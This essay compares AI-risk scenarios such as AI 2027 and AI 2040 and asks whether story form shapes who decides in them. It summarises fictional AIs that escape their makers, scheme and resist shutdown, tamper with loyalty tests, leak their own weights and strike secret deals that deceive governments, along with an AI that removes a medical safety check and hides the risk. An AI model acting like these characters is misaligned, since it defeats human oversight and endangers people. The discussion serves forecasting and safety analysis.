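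Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published his story in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. Its main actors are a company called OpenEye and its model U3. U3 escapes OpenEye's control without the company noticing, then helps start a war between the United States and China. National leaders make choices in that war, but in a situation U3 has arranged. As with Sable, the decisive moment is the AI's escape from its makers' control, and the AI makes the decision. A reader who knew only these two stories might object that one machine does almost everything, but would have little reason to object to the role of presidents and votes.

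### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is about avoiding a takeover. In Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A*, a wise American president proposes a joint system for regulating AI and China agrees. The authors want all the major world powers to join, Axios reported, and want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes the agreement as basically an arms control deal.

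The decisive moment in *AI 2040* is the agreement between the two governments, so of the four stories it depends most on a few leaders choosing well. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that, by 2028, the politicians in the scenario seem to have adopted the AI safety community's whole way of thinking about China and superintelligence. The same commenter pointed out that no government in the scenario simply takes over the AI companies. The team had already written about a similar intervention in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the President shuts down the AI projects of five companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

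Friedman makes a stronger version of the objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario cannot test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of *AI 2040* as a test, but a weaker one of it as a forecast, because its authors, Friedman reports, each give the plan only a 3–15% chance.

They also estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. Signing the treaty therefore settles much less than its place in the plot implies. Officials, inspectors and companies would have to maintain the agreement through ten years of ordinary decisions, which is close to a diffuse process.

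The team has also written scenarios without a clear outcome. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said he had written the shorter scenarios about alternative plans in less detail and left their endings ambiguous.

### The casts side by side

| Story | Named people who act | People known by office or role | Collective actors | AIs as characters | Decisive moment | Who decides |
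|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | None | President, General Secretary, OpenBrain's chief executive, whistleblower | OpenBrain, DeepCent, White House, Congress, Oversight Committee | Agent-3, Agent-4, Agent-5, DeepCent-2, Consensus-1 | 6–4 vote to continue using Agent-4 | Oversight Committee |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | None | The same, plus the Vice President | The same, plus rival American companies | Agent-3, Agent-4, Safer-1 to Safer-4, DeepCent-2 | 6–4 vote to slow down and reassess | Oversight Committee |
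| Sable story, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | None in a leading part | Galvanic's scientists | Galvanic | Sable | Sable slips through Galvanic's constraints | Sable |
| Clymer's story | None in a leading part | OpenEye's staff, national leaders | OpenEye, the United States, China | U3 | U3 escapes OpenEye's control | U3 |
| *AI 2040* | None in a leading part | American president, presidential candidates | American and Chinese governments, AI companies | None in a leading part | Agreement on a verified slowdown | The two governments |

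The claim about named characters fails for all four texts. The weaker claim that each story depends on actors who make a choice fits better. But those actors have little in common. One is a committee, two are machines and one is a pair of governments. If story form alone determined who decides, they would probably be more alike, so the writers' different beliefs about where control lies seem to matter too. Yudkowsky and Soares have the machine decide because they think people lose control once they build it. *AI 2040* leaves the decision to governments because its team wants governments to act.

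### Who takes the hero's place?

The protagonist is an AI in both the Sable story and Clymer's. In *AI 2027*, the role passes from one actor to the next. OpenBrain is the protagonist until autumn 2027, since readers see most events through their effect on the company. In the race ending, the role then goes to Agent-4, Agent-5, and finally Consensus-1, the joint successor that the American and Chinese AIs create. Human leaders still hold meetings and sign agreements, but from 2028 they mostly approve what their AIs have worked out.

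The slowdown ending also has a bargain between AIs. China's DeepCent-2 makes an offer to Safer-4 without its controllers' knowledge, and the two negotiate a public treaty to cover a secret one. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth, while DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing. Humans win because the stronger negotiator is on their side, or at least on the side of the Americans who control it.

Agent-4 is the most unusual of these protagonists. *AI 2027* distinguishes the collective of 300,000 copies from its members. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in its work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. The plot depends on whether the copies act as one character. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain defeats Agent-4 by breaking up the collective. Without their shared memory, the copies have to write to one another in English on the company's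 messaging system. Researchers also question isolated copies, which contradict one another.

*AI 2027* takes place mostly in the presidential term during which it was published, so anyone could identify its unnamed "President". In the slowdown ending, the Vice President easily wins the 2028 election. JD Vance, who was Vice President when the scenario appeared, has read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

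## What do the writers say they changed to make the story work?

On the day *AI 2027* came out, Scott Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the scenario was still "a giant, giant spreadsheet" when he joined the team. A spreadsheet of dated events sounds much like the plain outline needed for a fair comparison with the finished story. If Alexander started from one, the story form could have changed the forecast while he turned the spreadsheet into prose, or earlier, while his colleagues were choosing the events.

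### Writing it twice

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, described the earlier stage to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland wrote most of a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on forecasts of computing power and security. Kokotajlo has described the version that the team scrapped as a practice scenario.

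Both times they worked forwards, one period at a time. When they reached the strangest months of 2027, they stopped to run tabletop exercises. They took ideas from these games but did not copy any game's result. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says the biggest round of comments came at the end of December 2024. The team spent the next few months answering those comments and building the website while Alexander rewrote the text.

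Some of the content came from research outside the story. The team took the scenario's figures for computing power almost directly from a separate forecast. To decide what Agent-4 wants, the team listed possible goals, turned the list into a supplement, and gave Agent-4 the most likely one. Lifland recalls giving that goal only a 10% or 20% chance, because there were so many alternatives. Later in the project, the team finished its forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast progress would go afterwards, but Lifland said these mostly explained the team's reasoning about dates already in the scenario.

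At least one political event in the scenario changed between drafts because of real events. Kokotajlo recalls that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law in an earlier draft. The real bill failed, and the published scenario has no meaningful regulation of AI.

### Alexander's part

The foreword to *AI 2027* jokingly credits Alexander with "the fun parts of the story". Lifland told Filan that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but that his rewriting probably contributed a great deal to its success. Alexander told Patel that the team had asked him to help with the writing, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that the events remained the team's best guess.

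Alexander was open about wanting to persuade. AI executives were predicting AGI within a few years, and most people thought this was crazy, so he wanted to show the steps from the present to AGI, month by month, and "make it feel earned". He called this the easy part, and said the hard part was being right. He wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he hoped the scenario would make the team's timeline feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

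Readers of fiction find an ending convincing when earlier events have prepared them for it. A forecaster also has to supply intermediate steps, because a prediction of superintelligence without any mechanism would deserve little trust. Storytelling and forecasting conflict only when a step makes the ending more convincing without making it more likely. Alexander doesn't identify any such step in his remarks about *AI 2027*.

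Readers can't reliably identify Alexander's contribution by its tone. Max Harms, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted a line from the start of the race ending, "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work". He guessed that Alexander was responsible for the drama. Kokotajlo replied that the guess was mostly right about the scenario's language, but that he had written that line himself.

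### An ending with a destination

The *AI 2027* team says they had no particular ending in mind when they wrote the race branch. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the same branching point and looked for a way for humanity to survive, so they knew roughly where the story had to finish. They explain in a note that this branch was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

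Lifland gave Filan several reasons for adding a second ending. The team wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and thought that two would appeal to a wider range of readers. The first reason would apply equally to a technical report. The others concern readers, though one was meant to keep them from misjudging the team's confidence.

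The team also tried for some time to write a safer version of the slowdown, in which humanity would survive even if two or three extra months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find a way for world politics to allow this that seemed realistic, so they kept an ending in which people remain unsure whether their AI is safe and turn out to be lucky.

The writers were less strict about Agent-4's behaviour. A reader objected that an AI with superhuman skills was unlikely to do nothing while a committee decided to lock its shared memory. It could plant a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leak damaging facts about committee members who wanted to slow down. One of the authors replied that he had already considered such objections and decided not to change the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at corporate politics,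 that the committee might act out of its sight, and that hacking its way out would be very risky. He also accepted that the objection might make the slowdown ending less plausible, and said it was the best objection the team had received so far.

His reasons are sensible, but Agent-4 has to stay passive when the committee's vote is supposed to matter. If it interfered successfully, the hopeful branch would end there. The pressure to keep it passive comes from the decision to show humanity surviving, and an analyst writing a dry memo on how humanity might survive would face it too. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI essay that gives only his own views, Harms says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He thinks it is even less realistic than the scenario's writers do, but he doesn't object to an exercise in hope as long as readers know it is one.

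### What the notes admit

Most of the admissions in the notes, such as the skipped model releases and the choice of military contract, have little to do with drama. The authors also say little about the goals of China's AI because "it didn't seem important", although that AI shares control of the world with Agent-4's successor in the race ending. The research methods OpenBrain tries are a similar kind of choice to the contract. Lifland told Filan that they show something plausible could be tried, and that the team isn't at all confident about any particular one.

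"AI 2027" treats Agent-4's copies as a single agent. Its writers believe this is accurate, and it also makes the story easier to follow. Either reason would lead to the same text, so readers can't tell from the text which had more influence.

Three other choices affect the outcome. The first is that OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming. The authors say a real company could put much more or much less effort into looking for such behaviour, but they do not say that they needed the discovery for the plot.

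The second concerns how the AIs think. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English and start using "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't easily read. *AI 2027* says it is possible that the first AIs to automate research will still reason in mostly honest English. People would then notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the scenario, neuralese arrives without a vote, as one of several technical advances, so *AI 2027* itself identifies an engineering detail that could matter as much as the committee's vote.

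The third is extinction. Lifland told Filan that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He argued that keeping people alive would require very little of such an AI. A forecaster who describes a single future, whether in a story or a bare outline, has to choose one outcome even when the odds are about even. Lifland did not say that drama influenced the choice, but with odds that close, a slight preference for the starker ending would have been enough to decide it.

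### The year and the lead company

When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. New evidence and further modelling moved his median to 2028 before publication. He says the team considered setting the story's events about a year later, but decided this would take a lot of time and wouldn't change the implications. He says they would have rewritten it if 2027 had stopped looking plausible. 2027 remained roughly the most likely single year, while the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to *AI 2027*.

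Another co-author later said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee. This co-author also gave some weight to telling people that things could get strange very soon, but said that how well the date would spread was not an explicit consideration. The year therefore had a little to do with the message, as well as with the effort of changing it.

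Filan asked Lifland whether the story has one dominant company because readers find that easier to follow. Lifland answered that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead in early 2024, and that the default was to predict more of the same. As publication approached, the team noticed that the race was getting closer, but they left the story as it was because a large change has "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario". He now thinks they could have foreseen the race tightening, since OpenAI's lead came mostly from its head start in using large amounts of computing power.

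Within a week of publication, Harms objected that it was "very wrong" to describe one front-runner with competitors three or more months behind, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and notably different from one another. He expected them to stay close because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets, so one company's discoveries soon help the others. He was much more comfortable with merging the Chinese companies, because he expected their government to centralise them anyway.

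Kokotajlo replied that the team's tabletop exercises kept the companies separate, and that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as closer than he had realised. He still thought the scenario's choice was a reasonable guess because, even if the companies were level then, he expected one to be a couple of months ahead again within a few years. That is a fair defence of having a leader, but a weaker defence of the scenario's gap of three to nine months.

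The number of companies could change the ending. Lifland told Filan that in a closer race, companies would probably release new models sooner after building them. They might race harder because they don't trust one another, but power would be less likely to end up in one place. Some AIs might share human goals while others did not. Filan suggested that Agent-4 would also gain less by taking over one company if there were several. Lifland was unsure, because the government might favour one company and help it defeat the others.

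The story form probably affected *AI 2027* most clearly by making it laborious to revise, rather than by encouraging drama. The team updated its separate timeline forecasts, but the story kept its original year. Someone can change a published probability in a minute, while a dated outline takes longer to revise. A finished scenario takes longer still because its scenes depend on one another and it has statistics beside the text that, as Kokotajlo told Patel, update as people read. If the team had written only an outline, they might well have moved the year and narrowed the lead. By that test, the story form distorted the year slightly and may have distorted the lead in a way that matters more.

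### Too smooth for a thriller

Harms's other main objection was that events in *AI 2027* are "unrealistically smooth". He compared the team's method to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time. People who do that usually finish late, because they leave out what goes wrong. In the real world, a president might put enormous tariffs on computer chips, a superpower might start a war with its neighbour, or an important chief executive might turn out to be a criminal. Some surprises would speed AI up, but Harms argued that others could slow it down more.

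He also saw why the team had trouble fixing this. Adding a couple of strange events would make the story's general level of strangeness more realistic, but each particular event would be unlikely to happen. Lifland made the same point to Filan with an example. Suppose that some extremely strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likeliest next month will never include one. But over three years, the chance of at least one is

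1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

The uneventful history has only about a one in three chance of being right. It is still far more likely than any history in which the only such event comes in one particular month, each of which has about a 1% chance. A modal scenario can therefore be the best single guess and still contain fewer shocks than we should expect. Lifland said the team had tried to avoid this problem but had probably not gone far enough. He noted that including more shocks would also have given critics more to ridicule.

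Storytellers like surprises, but the team's own forecaster thinks *AI 2027* included too few, which counts against the idea that the story form pushed it towards drama. The team also left out the most familiar scene in stories about dangerous AI, the escape. Agent-4 stays inside its company, unlike Clymer's U3, which breaks out. Lifland explained that an escaped AI would lose most of its computing power and risk being noticed, whereas one that stayed could gradually win the trust of the company and then of the government.

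Harms came closer to the complaint about turning points when he discussed the heading "China Wakes Up". He distrusts stories in which a country or government suddenly wakes up, because people rarely change their whole outlook without a very large event. He thinks most sudden changes of opinion result from a gradual shift. In his view, even ChatGPT's release persuaded most people only that AI was probably important. The text under the heading describes a more gradual change than the heading suggests, since China's best researchers take a year to merge.

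Harms also expected the leak about Agent-4 to have less effect. He thought many serious people would call the newspaper's story exaggerated, OpenBrain's public relations staff would dispute it, and the President would be making other news. Harms did find an oversight committee plausible. He called most of his disagreements quibbles and thought the race ending was the only realistic path in the scenario. His doubts about sudden awakenings are based on his judgement of how people behave, not on data, but they come from someone who broadly accepts the forecast.

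### Flow and fiat

Alexander is more direct about *AI 2040* in *Introducing Plan A*, where he speaks only for himself. He says that the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after governments hand them some authority in 2040, and that this is "just for narrative flow". He argues that waiting would carry little risk by then, and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of solving everything, people should give them that time.

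This is the clearest admission in the four works that a writer changed something for the sake of the story, because Alexander would give different advice outside it. The change could amount to sixty years. He doesn't think it affects whether things end well, but *AI 2040* is a recommendation, and a policymaker who read only the story could reasonably conclude that it recommends building superintelligence in 2040.

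He also says that America is wise by "narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. *AI 2040* asks what would happen if the United States followed the best plan the team could devise, so it has to assume that the United States follows it. This assumption has little to do with narrative, since an ordinary policy paper also makes it when describing the benefits of a proposal. The team also moved its ideas about dividing up space into an epilogue and a supplement because, Alexander says, they worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

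Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic careful to challenge Sable, which sounds like a thriller writer's reason. But the change works against the book's conclusion, because a careful company is harder for an AI to defeat than a careless one. If they are right that Sable's route hardly matters, they could alter the middle of the story without changing the forecast.

### Sorting the reasons

| Choice | Reason the writers give | Kind of reason | What it could change |
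|---|---|---|---|
| Invented companies | Not singling out a real one | Diplomacy | Little |
| Minor releases left out | Length | Brevity | Little |
| Particular military contract | Need for something specific | Concreteness | Little |
| Copies of Agent-4 treated as one agent | They would have few factions | Belief | Who acts |
| Agent-4 caught scheming | Best guess about the company's effort and skill | Belief | Who decides, and the ending |
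| Hopeful ending | Exploring success, and not seeming overconfident | Analysis and communication | The ending |
| AGI in 2027 | Kokotajlo's median at first, later too much work to change | Belief, then mostly cost | The date, by about a year for Kokotajlo |
| One company well ahead | Best guess at first, later too much work to change | Belief, then cost | Who decides, and possibly the ending |
| Wise America in *AI 2040* | The plan assumes that America follows it | Premise | Who decides, and the ending |
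| Space left out of the main text of *AI 2040* | Not putting off policymakers | Diplomacy | Little |
| Explosion soon after the 2040 handover | Narrative flow | Narrative demand | The date, possibly by decades |
| Galvanic's precautions | A challenge for Sable | Narrative demand | Little, if the authors are right |

Only the last two choices were made for the sake of the story, and neither is in *AI 2027*. The admitted changes most likely to matter in *AI 2027* come from the effort of revising it and the wish to show a good outcome.

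The writers can report only the choices they noticed making and still remember. When Filan asked why the scenario has two endings, Lifland had to try to recall which reasons had mattered most. He gave even less detail about how the team decided that the AI would be misaligned at all, saying that this was probably just the team's median view at the start and that people find it hard to change their views. The takeover depends on that assumption, but his account doesn't show whether the team's view came from evidence, earlier arguments or stories they had read.

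The team also has an interest in describing its choices as best guesses, because readers would otherwise trust the scenario less. But Lifland volunteered that the race should have been closer and the events stranger, and people who are hiding things don't usually volunteer such criticisms.

Drafts would be better evidence than the writers' memories. Comparing the spreadsheet, the December 2024 draft and Alexander's versions would show whether any event appeared, moved or merged with another as the prose improved, and whether the committee was already in the spreadsheet. But the drafts wouldn't include a slower, less organised way for the same decision to come about if nobody on the team ever thought of one.

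## Do the casts and votes come from the story form or from something else?

Even if nobody on the *AI 2027* team thought of a slower route to the same decision, the story form may not be the reason. The team had already put presidents and executives into its tabletop exercises. Its members also believed that an intelligence explosion would be fast and mostly secret, and they wanted people in Washington and at AI companies to read the result. Any of these could fill a forecast with leaders and meetings, even if nobody was trying to hold a reader's attention.

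Each cause should leave its own traces:

- If story form supplies the actors, writers with very different beliefs should end up with similar casts, and the casts should shrink or vanish in reports and essays on the same subject.
- If the games supply them, the people in a scenario should match the seats at the table, and different seats should produce a different cast.
- If beliefs supply them, writers who expect slow, public change should write about crowds and institutions even in a story. Writers who expect a fast and secret explosion should concentrate on a few insiders even in a dry memo.
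- If the audience supplies them, texts for officials should give officials the leading parts.

The causes are hard to separate in practice because people who expect a fast intelligence explosion also design the games about it and invite some of the officials they want to reach.

### A dozen people around a table

Each player in a tabletop exercise needs a part. The *AI 2027* game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page on the scenario's website. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last period in the scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. It expects governments to stay out until about then and to consider extreme moves afterwards.

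In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one game. A dozen people sat around a conference table, including the President, his chief of staff, and one man who played the whole AI safety field. Adler rolled dice to set the AI's starting values, and the result was that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Adler admits that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be.

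The game turns groups into single actors before anyone writes any prose. Hundreds of safety researchers who disagree widely become one character with one plan. The format also limits how much can happen, since fourteen players and eight half-hour rounds allow at most 112 turns. The imaginary hospital group that came to depend on its software made 412 purchases, too many to play out one by one, so a facilitator would have to announce the dependence as background.

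Within those limits, the games vary widely. The AI Futures Project reports that most end with superintelligence. In some, governments fail to notice what is happening and lose power to the leading company. The AI is loyal in some games and disloyal in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a third world war happens in a few. The team gives different counts of how many games fed into the scenario, from "more than a dozen" to about 25, and says it has run over 30 in total. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists.

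In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gave Sun an example of what the team learned. During one game, players told their AIs to invent a reliable lie detector for humans. This made an arms treaty possible, since each side could question the other's leaders daily about cheating. The president then tested his own people for loyalty, many failed, and the country went through a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought about any of this until it happened.

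This is a real discovery about causes, because a lie detector changes which promises people can trust. But it is also the kind of discovery that people playing leaders would make, since a lie detector matters soonest to those who negotiate treaties and fear betrayal. Players in the roles of a school, an insurance company and a divorce court would probably have found other uses for it.

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed a similar game, Intelligence Rising, so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about AI. Its players play elected officials, their advisers, and chief executives with their teams, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43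 games in four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and nations are hard to reconcile.

Those conclusions appear in a journal article, which has no plot or ending, yet they are still about companies and states. This counts against story form as the source of these large actors. The article is weaker evidence that companies and states are the actors who matter, because the designers had already chosen them. Players could not have concluded from the games that hospital managers, for example, were more important. The findings also come from what facilitators noticed, and running a game about races would have led them to notice races.

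An exercise can also include a committee simply because American governments convene one in a crisis. In exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President. They hear about an AI emergency, discuss options that their staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. A forecaster who asked how Washington would respond to a disloyal AI might well include a committee even in a bare outline.

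The roles in a wargame change when its designers ask a different question. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes an exercise that began as the *AI 2027* game. The organisers ran it once unchanged, to learn the mechanics, and then rebuilt it around animal welfare. Their players represented meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media, along with governments and AI companies. The added groups were presumably already relevant to the future of AI a month earlier, when the first game had no roles for them.

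The instructions that players receive also affect the outcome. In one game with a premise like that of *AI 2040*, the American government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and the humans won easily because they managed to pause. In another, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. Two games prove little, but both outcomes depended a lot on which country was given those qualities before play began.

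The games therefore explain a good part of the cast of *AI 2027*, but they explain the vote less well. Kokotajlo traces the lie detectors to a game, but he doesn't say the same of the Oversight Committee, and the rules don't require a ten-person vote.

### The 250 people who know

In a note, *AI 2027* counts the people with access to OpenBrain's secret work. Of the 200 company staff, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on testing for dangerous abilities and 10 on alignment. The other 10 are executives. Of the 50 government officials, 15 are from the White House, 10 each are from the defence department, the energy department and the cybersecurity agency, and 5 are from the AI Safety Institute. Several people on the project are also spies, often because China is threatening their families.

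People outside this group can't object to a danger they haven't heard of, and of the 250 people inside it, 10 (4%) work on alignment. In another note, the team explains that Congress and the courts don't step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The companies also have reasons to cooperate with the White House, which can cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps slow down their competitors.

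Speed shrinks the group further, because a legislature could take six months to arrange hearings. The team estimates that Agent-4's copies go through about a decade's worth of "history" in two months, long enough for ideas to spread among them, change and compete. For Agent-5 in the race ending, six months amount to about a century.

*AI 2027* therefore does contain a diffuse process, but among the AIs. New beliefs spread through hundreds of thousands of copies without any one copy deciding it. The team mentions this only in a note and otherwise treats the copies as one actor. Human society goes through no comparable process in the autumn of 2027 because, on the team's assumptions, there isn't time.

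Those assumptions depend on a technical dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes two bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power could keep AI from improving quickly, and slow factory building or regulation could keep it from changing the economy quickly. Someone who takes both seriously will expect decades of gradual change, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then gets a little smarter again. *AI 2027* rejects the first bottleneck, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from such improvements in methods.

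A forecaster who changed her mind about how long the transition would take would have to replace nearly the whole cast. Over decades, thousands of companies, several presidents and a generation of schoolchildren would all affect the result, while over a few months the people already involved would decide it. Her belief about timing would shape a plain dated outline as strongly as it shapes a story, so its effects are part of the forecast rather than a product of the story form.

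The European scenarios by CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, vary the relevant beliefs about how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In the slow scenario, "The Plateau", the models of 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data limits progress, and by 2027 the frontier has shifted to small, cheap models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. These assumptions leave no role for a committee or for 250 people with a secret, but the summary still treats Europe as a single character, which seizes the moment while American investment stalls.

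Belief in a fast, secret intelligence explosion also doesn't explain why the outcome depends on a single vote. It implies that few people can act, but those few could settle the matter through many small choices, such as how closely to monitor a model, which experiments to approve and whose warning to forward. The 25 people on security and monitoring probably make several such choices a day.

The intended audience would influence the story in the same direction as the team's beliefs, so its effect is hard to isolate. The team sought comments from think-tank staff and congressional aides, and a reader in government will be more interested in a story in which the government matters. But Kokotajlo also thinks this way when he isn't writing a story. He told Sun that the best hope was "getting the bus driver to slam the brakes". That comparison gives one person the power to stop AI development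 quickly. Somebody who thought millions of people controlled it, with no single way to stop them all, would have chosen a different comparison.

### Two more companies

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* comes closest to an experiment, because it comes from the same group as *AI 2027* and takes the same form. The AI Futures Project says it changed two main premises. OpenBrain now has close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is somewhat more competent, and that AIs are better at persuasion. The dates stay the same, because the team didn't want to change too much at once. With five altered premises, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change, but it still shows which features of the story stay the same.

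| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Scenario with close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 1 month |
| Events that prompt new oversight | A leaked memo | Four deaths in a hospital network, then a leaked memo |
| Who decides what to do about Agent-4 | Oversight Committee, by 6–4 | The President, after AIs and federal experts test it |
| Agent-4's response | Little resistance | Lets Chinese hackers copy it, then releases itself to the world |
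| Company that receives most of the computing power | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
| Final settlement | A public treaty covering a secret deal between two AIs | A public treaty covering a deal among three AIs |

Competition first lets people outside the companies learn about powerful models sooner. The three companies need customers and investors, so they release these models earlier than they otherwise would. Office automation spreads, and unemployment jumps. Then a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the program faster, the AI removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's records show that the AI had identified the risk and didn't mention it.

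The deaths set off protests. Congress passes a law that lets the energy department examine the most advanced models, and votes $1.5 billion for safety research. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. By the time the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the public and the government already have a reason to take it seriously. The scenario's lead author considers this the main benefit of a close race, because people outside the companies see what AI can do while they can still respond.

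The secrecy in *AI 2027* follows partly from OpenBrain's long lead, which the team kept partly to avoid rewriting the story. The small cast may therefore partly reflect the work a rewrite would have taken rather than the team's latest beliefs.

The committee vote disappears. After the leak, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for hidden disloyalty. Agent-4 tampers with its records and draws attention to its rival's most suspicious behaviour, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be disloyal. He then uses emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. An Oversight Committee appears only after these decisions, and the scenario doesn't report how it votes.

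The team could easily have written another close vote if readers needed one. Identifiable actors still made the decisions, which passed from a committee to a president and later to the AIs. Agent-4 publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough chips can run it, and more than a dozen countries do. On 4 December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, and within weeks the AIs negotiate a settlement. China's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the other quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

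A commenter under the AI Futures Project's post doubted the first of these turning points. He saw no reason for people to care so much about four hospital deaths when they forget terrorist attacks within days, and guessed that an accident would have to kill about 10,000 people to cause such a shift. He thought the leaked memo would make headlines for only a day. In support, he cited polls that rank AI as the least important issue. Harms had similarly criticized the leak in *AI 2027*. The objection is hard to answer with evidence, because the few shocks that change a great deal often look beforehand like the many that change nothing.

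Another commenter wanted more attention to particular actors. He argued that the leading AI companies have behaved differently from one another, so forecasters should name the one that is ahead. If he is right, a thinner account would leave out some identities that help predict what will happen.

The ending surprised the scenario's lead author. He had completely changed the middle of the plot, but the story still ended much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with a treaty and Consensus-1 to enforce it. He tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He couldn't tell whether he had found "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or had lacked imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

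A note by the scenario's writer gives another reason for caution. He thinks the deal could also have collapsed, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover, and finds it hard to say which outcome is likelier. He wrote the version in which the deal holds largely because it was "more tractable to model", so the scenario avoids a world war largely for that reason rather than because of evidence or drama. An analyst working from an outline would face the same pressure, since peace under a treaty is easier to describe than a war between superhuman AIs.

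Kokotajlo's comments on the scenario suggest that he treats the team's games as evidence about the world. He found months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he took the pattern seriously because similar things happen quite often in the games. They are at best weak evidence about how often treaties follow crises, because four-hour games played by people who care about AI risk will tend to produce agreements or wars before time runs out.

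He also conceded that Agent-4 giving up so easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was a flaw. The hopeful branch didn't strictly need a passive Agent-4, because in the new scenario Agent-4 fights back and people still survive and keep the Earth, though they lose three quarters of space.

### When the AI stays mediocre

One sceptic of the intelligence explosion has written a scenario that uses the same story form but makes the opposite main assumption. In it, AI never becomes smarter than people but ruins society anyway because people trust it too much.

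He opens with a customer, Thom Bradley, a property developer who designs an apartment block by chatting with a bot from Vastum, a company that has bought an architecture firm and dismissed nearly all its architects. Thom loves the drawings. The finished building has a basement in the wrong place, no boiler room and permanent mould, but it was so cheap that Thom makes a bigger profit than usual. The tenants suffer, and because of a housing shortage they have nowhere else to go. Vastum and its imitators then do the same to medicine, teaching and science, and the remaining experts wear themselves out correcting the mistakes.

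Thom is a typical developer. Nothing would have changed if he had hired an architect, because thousands of other developers are making the same bargain. A writer can use such a character to show one small action in detail and then say that it happened everywhere, but readers have to take that last claim on trust. The story of one apartment block shows how a bad bargain works, but not whether 5% or 90% of industries would accept it, and the forecast depends on that number.

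The story also shows how strongly a writer can be drawn to create a main character. Vastum begins as an example of a kind of company and ends up with government contracts, friendly media and a hand in military reform. The long decline ends in a single event, when a Vastum loyalist connects an AI to the nuclear warning system after a chatbot has assured the chief executive ten times that this is safe. The AI mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

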